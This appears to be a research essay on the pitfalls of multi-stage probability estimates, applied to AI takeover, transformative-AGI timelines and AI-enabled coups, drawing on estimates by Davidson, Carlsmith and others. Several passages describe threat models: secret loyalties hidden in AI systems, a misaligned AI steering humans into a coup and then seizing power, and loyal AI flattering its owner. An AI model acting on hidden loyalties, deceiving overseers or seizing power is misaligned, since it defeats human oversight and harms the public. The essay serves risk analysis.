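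The superforecasters also answered a more direct question. They gave a 6% chance that out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most things people can) will cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070. This is six times their 1% staged estimate, but part of the gap arises because the 6% assumes that AGI arrives, which they thought was 40% likely. If nearly all of their 1% comes from futures with AGI, their estimate of the risk by 2070 in those futures is about 2.5%. The remaining factor of two or so might be due to the extra 130 years or to the absence of a list of stages. We can't tell which from these answers.

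Carlsmith said the written reviews hadn't moved him much, and that he wasn't sure how far to defer to superforecasters on questions this distant, where their record counts for less. But he conceded that he would have become more confident if they had given higher numbers than his, so he had to become somewhat less confident when they didn't.

### Ten steps to 2043

The most elaborate staged estimate in the dispute is about a much earlier point in the story. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* for a contest in 2023. By transformative AGI they mean AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The contest's judges put the chance of this by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders got 0.4%, after dividing some of their seven events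 further to make ten steps:

| Step, by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| People find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
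| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't | 90% |
| Wars don't | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |

They acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds" and that a good sceptic ought to ask whether the framework is fair. For the product to reach even 10%, the steps would have to average 79%, and theirs average 58%.

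Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believed they had avoided both of the usual mistakes, which are missing routes and failing to condition each step on the earlier ones. They said their steps were general enough to cover almost any kind of AGI, and they listed the places where imagining the earlier steps had changed their minds. They assumed that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than ours does, which raised their probability for that step. But they also thought such a world would be more prone to war and heavy regulation, because a country about to lose its economy and its army to American AI might lash out, and frightened workers would demand action. This negative dependence between steps lowered their estimate.

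Their critics still found some faults in the conditioning. A war over Taiwan would stop most of the world's AI chip production today, but it would matter much less if the chip step had come true and factories had spread elsewhere. Heavy regulation would also slow research and chip-making, so a world in which both had already succeeded is probably one without much regulation. One of the two authors accepted the point about Taiwan and said that their odds might be too closely tied to today's factories.

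The most interesting criticism was about timing. The first five steps multiply to about 1%. If something that unlikely happens before 2043, it will probably happen only just before, leaving very little time for a war or a pandemic to derail it. Yet the last five steps together give a 62% chance of derailment. The reply was that this figure meant the chance of derailment in a world that would otherwise have been on track. That is a legitimate definition, and it lets a pandemic in 2025 count. But then the paper was wrong to raise the risk of war and regulation on the grounds that AGI already exists, because for most of the period AGI wouldn't exist yet.

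This criticism alone can't support the judges' numbers, because dropping all five derailments only raises the estimate from 0.4% to 1.1%. The same critic found a more important omission. The list includes events that could derail progress toward AGI but none that could put it back on track, such as an international race to build AGI, an expensive early AGI that makes the missing scientific breakthroughs, or an economic boom that increases investment in the field. If each of these three had a 5% chance of being enough, the total would be about 14%. With a 1% chance each, it would still be about 3%, eight times the original. One author replied that including these events was very reasonable and led to much higher numbers.

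The critic admitted that 5% might be too high, because it is much harder to make a world that would miss the target by decades reach it than to make a world that would barely reach it miss. Nobody knows the right figure, but in this case a 1% guess about something missing from the list mattered more than all the care taken over the ten steps.

The 0.4% also isn't an upper limit on the probability of an AI takeover by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves point out that an AI system able to wipe out humanity would only have to do it once, so it wouldn't matter whether it could also do everyone's job for less than $25 an hour. Several of their steps are necessary for AI to transform the economy but not for it to cause a disaster.

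Their deadline is more than 16 years away, and none of the ten steps has been settled. The first two look more likely than they did in 2023, since AI systems now do a substantial share of AI research at one leading company, according to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues. But raising both steps to 90% only brings the product of all ten probabilities to 1.3%, if the other eight stay the same.

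If people had the algorithms by 2030, the cost, robot and chip steps should also become more likely, because there would be 13 years left to make the algorithms cheaper, build the robots and expand the factories, with AI helping at each step. Suppose a forecaster therefore also raised the cost step to 50%, the robots to 80% and the chips to 70%, and left every derailment alone (these numbers are also invented). Her estimate would go from 0.4% to 8.6%, although she had changed only half of the steps and set none of them above 90%.

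## How do these errors affect estimates of AI-enabled power grabs?

People have published far fewer probabilities for AI-enabled power grabs than for AI takeover. The best-known ones come from Davidson, who gave them in interviews. He calls them rough, but they involve so few steps that we can work out how much each kind of error would change them.

### The published numbers

Davidson gave his 10% estimate for the United States on AXRP in August 2025, and said an AI takeover was about as likely. His 30-year estimate of 10% comes from a Future of Life Institute Podcast interview, which The Cognitive Revolution also carried. In that interview, he compared it with about 2% from existing political trends, ignoring AI.

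The sources from 2026 mostly describe the danger without a number. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts, whose top concerns included democratic backsliding and AI companies gaining power over the governments meant to oversee them. An expert can be very worried about something she thinks is 2% likely, so the survey doesn't give us a probability. The July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* lists ways in which AI could go very badly for the United States or humanity within a decade or so. It expresses particular concern about concentration of power, but says only that AI will more likely than not turn out well. 80,000 Hours calls the probability of extreme power concentration high enough to be very concerning, also without a figure, though it quotes a Metaculus forecast about autonomous weapons.

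| Source | Probability | Outcome | Place | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson on AXRP | about 10% | AI-enabled coup | United States | none given |
| Davidson on AXRP | about 10% | AI takeover | none given | none given |
| Davidson on The Cognitive Revolution | about 10% | AI-enabled coup | United States | 30 years |
| Davidson on The Cognitive Revolution | about 2% | the same risk, ignoring AI | United States | 30 years |
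| *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* | under 50% (implied) | AI goes very badly in any way | United States or the world | about a decade |
| Metaculus, quoted by 80,000 Hours | 30% | a country fields a lethal weapon that needs no human in the loop | any G20 country | 2030 |

The last two rows are not estimates of a power grab. The Metaculus forecast covers one step that a robot-army coup would need. The essay also includes a guess that if AI goes badly, the cause will be a "hot mess", a combination of many problems rather than one big one. If we take this to cover more than half of the bad cases, less than 25% is left for all disasters with a single main cause, including terrorism, misaligned AI, the rise of authoritarian countries and a domestic power grab. This limit is consistent with both Davidson's 10% and an estimate of 1%.

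Even these few estimates have been repeated without some of their conditions. Davidson told his interviewer that he was thinking about the United States, but The Cognitive Revolution's introduction gives the 10% chance over 30 years without naming the country. A listener could easily take it for the chance of a coup somewhere in the world, which Davidson must think is higher, since he finds an executive coup in an autocracy such as China or Russia "worryingly likely". The Future of Life Institute Podcast's chapter list mentions his estimates for the next 5 and 30 years, but when the host asked about five years, Davidson said it was tough and gave no number. When the host asked whether it was plausible that one chief executive could end up controlling the world, Davidson answered "A hundred percent", meaning that he agreed it was plausible.

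It isn't clear how the 10% and the 2% fit together. If the 10% is the chance of any coup, AI adds eight percentage points. If it covers only coups that use AI, the total chance of a coup could be as high as 12%, or as low as 10% if every coup that would have happened anyway used AI too. The estimate also depends on what counts as AI-enabled. Davidson says the scenarios he worries about most require AI that does most AI research, or robots that can replace soldiers, but he also thinks today's systems could already help a government with surveillance and make backsliding worse. Counting that kind of backsliding should raise the estimate.

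A forecaster could estimate the missing five-year figure by treating the date as a stage of its own. Davidson expects the most dangerous period to end eventually, because AI systems could maintain a balance of power once they run the economy, the government and the army. He thinks the danger could arise and be resolved within four years. Suppose there is an 80% chance that this period comes within 30 years, a 20% chance that it comes within five, and a 12.5% risk of a coup whenever it comes (all three numbers are invented). The overall risk is then 10% over 30 years and 2.5% over five. But an early start would leave less time to prepare. If that raised the risk from 12.5% to 20%, the five-year figure would be 4%, and the 30-year figure would stay at 10% only if the risk after a later start were 10%.

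### Where the 10% comes from

Davidson gave the 10% estimate before explaining it. Filan then asked why it wasn't higher or lower, and Davidson sorted the steps into likely and doubtful ones.

He thinks it likely that very few companies will build superintelligent AI. The government could use its monopoly on force to gain a lot of control over that AI, and if it doesn't, power will stay with the companies, whose chief executives face few effective checks. He also thinks those executives will probably use their AI to gain a bit more influence for themselves. For example, he says Elon Musk has altered the prompts of Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company, to make it promote political views Musk likes.

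He put the two doubtful steps at about 40% each. A company executive has to do something egregious (the act), and the plan then has to work (the success).

Multiplying the two gives 16%, so the likely steps presumably bring the total down to 10%. For that, their combined probability would have to be 62.5%:

0.625 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.10

The 62.5% is an illustrative number that Davidson never stated, but it is reasonable. Four steps with an 89% chance each would produce it.

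Davidson already had the 10% when he chose the two 40% figures to explain it, so they do little to confirm it. He could have chosen 30% or 50% just as easily. But the explanation did make him wonder whether the 10% should be higher.

The multiple-stage fallacy gets worse with more steps, so it can't distort his estimate much when only two steps are doubtful. The two 40% figures matter more. If both were 20%, the total would be 2.5%, and if both were 60%, it would be 22.5%. Neither pair seems unreasonable for events that have never happened.

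The likely steps can be disputed too. In the survey of AI researchers that 80,000 Hours cites, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of human-level AI. A forecaster who thought a company coup required such progress might replace the 62.5% with 20%, which would give a total of 3.2%. Davidson would probably reply that a coup within 30 years doesn't require explosive progress. He relies on it mainly for the next five years, when he thinks there would be little risk without it.

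### Do plotters know when they can win?

The 40% for success could be the probability that the plan works in the futures where an executive actually tries it, which is the conditional probability that the chain rule needs. It could also be the probability that such a plan would work if an executive tried it at some arbitrary moment. Davidson asked whether "this" would actually work out, so he was probably imagining an attempt that had already begun. If so, the product needs no correction. But someone using his method could easily estimate the second probability by mistake.

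The two answers differ because people don't launch coups at random. Suppose that in 100 futures where all the likely steps have happened, a coup would work in 40 if an executive tried, and executives do try in 40, though not necessarily the same 40. If they had no idea of their chances, they would try in 16 of the futures where a coup would work and 24 of those where it wouldn't, so 40% of attempts would succeed. If they could partly tell, they might try in 24 of the futures where it would work and 16 of the others. Then 60% of attempts would succeed, and the overall estimate would rise from 10% to 15%. If they could tell perfectly, every attempt would succeed and the estimate would be 25%.

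A company executive has good reasons to wait for favourable odds. Failure could mean prison, and as Filan pointed out, the heads of AI companies seem to have comfortable lives already. A plotter with superhuman AI could also use it to estimate the odds well.

On the other hand, Davidson thinks plotters might not know until quite late whether a secret loyalty would stay hidden. Outsiders might test the public version of the system in ways the company didn't expect, and employees with better tools might look inside it. Records of the training data could survive. Someone could invent a new test five years later and run it on a stored copy. The AI adviser might not be much use either. On The Cognitive Revolution, Davidson and his interviewer discussed how an AI system made extremely loyal to one person might just agree with whatever that person said. A would-be dictator whose AI flatters him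 could badly overestimate his chances.

Resistance would instead lower the overall estimate, to about 6% if it cut the chance of success from 40% to 25%. Davidson's 40% for the act already allows for general precautions, so the drop to 25% should reflect only reactions to the plot itself. For example, a rival company might find a secret loyalty while auditing another company's AI. Davidson proposes such audits as a safeguard, and also suggests letting one company's AI run a military robot while another's can shut it down.

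Such reactions are weaker than they look if the people who notice don't act because they lack authority or are waiting to see who wins.

A shared cause could link the act and the success even if plotters knew nothing about their chances and nobody reacted to the plot. Weak oversight, for example, makes it easier both to plant a secret loyalty and to use it. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* argues that Congress and the courts have been much slower than the executive branch in adapting to AI, which is a reason to think oversight could stay weak. Suppose oversight is weak in half of possible futures, where the act and the success each have a 60% chance, and strong in the other half, where each has a 20% chance. Both still average 40%, but the chance that both happen is 20% rather than 16%, which makes the overall estimate 12.5%.

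| Assumption (all include 62.5% for the likely steps) | The act | The success, given the act | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two are unrelated | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Oversight is weak in half of the futures | 40% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Plotters can partly tell when they would win | 40% | 60% | 15% |
| The attempt provokes resistance | 40% | 25% | 6% |
| Plotters can partly tell, but provoke resistance | 40% | 37.5% | 9% |

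The last row starts from 60% and reduces it by the same proportion that resistance reduced the 40%. The two corrections nearly cancel, partly by coincidence, but the example shows why someone who has found one good reason to raise the conditional probability should also look for reasons to lower it. The reasons to raise it seem somewhat stronger to me in the case of a secret company plot, because secrecy weakens resistance. The balance is much less clear for a president acting in public.

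### What past coups can tell us

Ordinary coups provide a check on estimates of the chance of success. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. The first stage, an attempt, was rare, at seven or eight a year, but the second stage, success, followed about half the time.

The one-half success rate describes groups of officers that went ahead with a coup, most of which presumably thought they could win, so it is not the chance that an arbitrary group could take over its country. Powell and Thyne also counted only open attempts, leaving out plots that the police discovered or the plotters abandoned. Suppose that out of 100 plots, 50 reach the point where troops move, and 25 of those succeed. The success rate is then 50% for attempts but 25% for plots, so a forecaster who multiplied the chance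 of a plot by 50% would get twice the right answer.

Davidson's act is more like the start of a plot than the moment when troops move. An executive who gives an AI system a secret loyalty may have to keep it hidden for years before using it. So if history were the only guide, the success rate after the act should be below half, and 40% would look a little high.

AI could change the rate in either direction, though. Davidson explained to AXRP the political scientist Naunihal Singh's argument, from the book *Seizing Power*, that a coup succeeds when soldiers come to expect it to. Most soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so they try to join whichever side will win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they already have the army's support, or they gather the top commanders, declare that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone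 objects. This helps explain how ten soldiers could carry out a coup in Ghana in 1981, an example from 80,000 Hours.

AI systems that are loyal to the plotters don't need any such persuasion. Davidson thinks that control of about 10% of a military's AI systems might be enough if the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. But a bluff on the radio might not work on AI systems that follow the law, because their actions wouldn't depend on which side seemed to be winning. So the design of the systems the plotters don't control could matter as much as the number they do.

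Forecasters who use historical data can easily forget that the rate of attempts depends on the chance of success. Suppose that in a mature democracy without powerful AI there is a 1% chance of a coup attempt over 30 years, and an attempt has a 20% chance of working, so the chance of a successful coup is 0.2%. Powerful AI then raises an attempt's chance of working to 60%. A forecaster who leaves the chance of an attempt at 1% gets 0.6%. But people in mature democracies rarely attempt coups partly because they expect to fail. If better odds raised the chance of an attempt to 10%, the chance of a successful coup would be 6%. Most of that increase comes from the extra attempts, and historical data can't show how many there would be.

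Powell and Thyne's count also leaves out many of the power grabs Davidson has in mind. They define a coup as an attempt to unseat the sitting executive, so their data exclude a president who dismantles the checks on his own power. They also count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a much weaker standard than permanent control.

There is no clear way to count attempts at an executive coup, and a failure needn't be final. Hugo Chávez led a failed military coup in Venezuela in 1992, went to prison, and won the presidency six years later. If three independent attempts each had a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 49%. A company executive caught planting a secret loyalty in an AI system probably wouldn't get another try, but a president who lost a court case over his control of the army's robots could try again with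 a different legal argument.

### The company and the president

Davidson's two doubtful steps concern a power grab by a company executive, so they leave out coups by a head of state. He therefore wondered about adding the probabilities of the two routes. If each were 10%, the total would be between 10% and 20%, depending on how much the routes overlap.

Some of his own reasoning suggests a total near the bottom of that range. His likely steps divide the future into two cases, one in which the government takes control of the most powerful AI and one in which the companies keep it. If a coup can come only from whoever has control, the forecaster should average over the two cases instead of adding them. If the cases are equally likely and each carries a 10% risk, the total is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 10% = 10%. Adding would be right only if each route had a 10% chance before anyone knew who would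 have control, which would require a 20% risk within each case.

The two cases aren't completely separate, because a president might push a company into giving him special access without taking it over. Policy also affects both. 80,000 Hours warns that stricter government oversight of AI companies could make a company power grab harder and a grab by government officials easier. Anyone who considered only the company route would overestimate the benefit of such a policy.

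There is also little reason to give both routes the same number. A company has its own best AI by default, but it has to hide a secret loyalty from everyone else. A president has to get hold of the AI, but can then act openly and claim legal authority. According to Davidson, current law might even allow the army to programme its robots to obey the commander in chief. The executive route also starts from the 2% risk that Davidson sees without AI. He finds considerations on both sides, so the 10% for the executive route is a placeholder rather than his estimate.

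The number of companies raises a similar problem. A forecaster might estimate a 4% risk of a coup by the head of one dominant AI company, then calculate a total of nearly 12% because there are three leading companies. But the 4% estimate was for a dominant company. With three rivals of similar strength, there are more potential plotters, but each is less likely to succeed because the other companies can inspect the plotter's systems and may run half of the army's machines. Davidson thinks that even two separate companies would provide much of this protection, since a secret loyalty in one company's AI isn't strong evidence of one in the other's.

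### Adding the risk of AI takeover

Davidson's 10% for a coup and 10% for an AI takeover add up to a 20% chance of one or the other only if no future counts as both. That depends on whether "coup" includes cases where people seize power and AI systems later turn this to their own advantage.

Davidson thinks a misaligned AI could nudge someone already interested in seizing power, then carry out the coup in a way that let the AI take control later. He doubts that AI would need to hypnotise anyone, since many heads of state and technology executives already want power.

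Suppose that in 100 futures, a group uses AI to overthrow the government in 12. The group keeps power in 9 of these and loses it to AI systems in the other 3. In 7 more futures, AI systems take over without a coup. The risk of a coup is then 12% and the risk of AI takeover is 10%. The chance of at least one is 19%, not the sum of 22%, because both happen in 3 futures.

Those numbers also imply that the chance of AI takeover is 25% (3 in 12) after a coup and 8% (7 in 88) without one, though forecasters rarely state this kind of conditional probability. Two participants in an online discussion of Forethought's report argued about whether a coup should raise the chance of a takeover in this way.

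One participant thought a successful coup would make a later AI takeover much less likely. It would end the race to build AI within that country. It would also be good evidence of alignment, because AI systems able to seize a country would have handed power to the person who ordered them to do it. The same participant argued that the plotters would have to trust their AI completely, because most people would oppose them and so couldn't help supervise it. If the AI were misaligned, the attempt would probably end in an AI takeover, so coups that leave people in charge would come mostly from futures in which alignment was going well.

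The other participant wasn't convinced. The international race might continue, and a misaligned AI that had found human allies useful for taking one country might keep using them for a while. A coup would also be strong evidence of incompetence, since almost nobody wants a power grab. Some of the precautions against one, such as tight security and checking AI systems for hidden goals, also protect against AI takeover, so a world that had failed to take them would probably have neglected alignment too.

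The first participant conceded that this was partly a matter of definition, since rule by a human leader whom the AI systems were certain to replace could count as either a human or an AI takeover. The rest depends on timing. If the AI systems still obey the new ruler after a few years, that is fairly good evidence that alignment worked. Obedience just after the coup is much weaker evidence, because an AI waiting for a chance to take over would also obey, but the evidence of incompetence is there from the first day. A forecaster adding the two risks should therefore probably raise the chance of AI takeover when she imagines a recent coup, and lower it when she imagines one that has lasted.

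Fear of misaligned AI could also deter coups. Filan suggested that an executive who was 95% sure his AI was loyal might not accept a 1 in 20 chance of handing the world to it. Davidson thought this would deter few people who were already willing to release the same AI widely, because adding a secret loyalty wouldn't make it much more dangerous to them. If Filan is right, coups will be rarest in the futures where AI looks least trustworthy, and the risks from coups and misaligned AI will overlap less.

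Policies can also lower one risk while raising another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* points out that restricting access to powerful AI may help against terrorists or loss of control, but concentrates power in the hands of those who still have access. An estimate of coup risk that assumes open access therefore can't simply be added to an estimate of takeover risk that assumes strict controls.

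### Checking an estimate, step by step

Suppose a forecaster called Clara wants to estimate the chance of an AI-enabled power grab in the United States by the end of 2045. All her numbers are invented. Before she lists any steps, she writes down a direct estimate of 5%, so that she can't choose it later to match the product of the steps' probabilities.

She then describes each step precisely enough for somebody else to judge whether it has happened, and states what it assumes:

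| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| AI can do nearly all the work that a coup used to need soldiers and officials for | 70% |
| One leader can direct that AI without anyone else's approval | 30% |
| The leader tries to seize power | 30% |
| The leader ends up with power that courts, Congress and elections can't check | 60% |

The product is 3.8%, close to her 5%. That is only mildly reassuring because both numbers rest on her own judgment, so she varies how much the last two steps depend on the earlier ones. If one leader can already direct such powerful AI alone, Congress has probably failed to regulate it, and an attempt might be more tempting and harder to stop. Setting the last two steps at 40% and 70% raises the product to 5.9%. But the leader's position might also have frightened everyone else into watching closely, and setting those steps at 20% and 40% lowers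 the product to 1.7%. She keeps 1.7% to 5.9% as her range.

Next she merges the last two steps and estimates a 30% chance that a leader with that much control ends up with unchecked power, although the two separate steps multiply to only 18%. She looks for the reason and realises that a president could gain unchecked power gradually, without ever doing anything she would call an attempt, so her list had required a step that the outcome doesn't need. She keeps the 30%, which raises her estimate to 6.3%.

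Splitting a step can reveal the opposite mistake, an estimate that is too high. Davidson mentions several ways a company plot could fail: outsiders might detect the secret loyalty, it might not spread to the army's specialised systems, the armed forces might take back control, or the AI might be loyal to nobody. If Clara gave the plotters a 70% chance of getting past each of these, their chance of success would be 24%. To keep her estimate at 40%, she would have to raise each chance to about 80%. She might decide that 40% was too high, or that plotters who controlled a tenth of the machines wouldn't need the loyalty to spread further.

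Then she lists the routes she has left out. A foreign government could hack an automated army, or, long before AI could replace all the soldiers, a president with a few loyal drone units could pressure the generals not to intervene. She thinks such routes would succeed in about 1% of the futures she hasn't already counted, which raises her estimate to 7.2%.

Finally, she checks for overlap with AI takeover. She thinks that in about one in six of these futures, the AI systems would later take power from the new rulers. She moves those cases to her estimate of AI takeover, which leaves 6%. If she is as unsure about the dependence as her earlier range suggests, the answer could be between about 3% and 9%. The range would be wider if it also allowed for errors in the 70% or the 30% at the top of her list.
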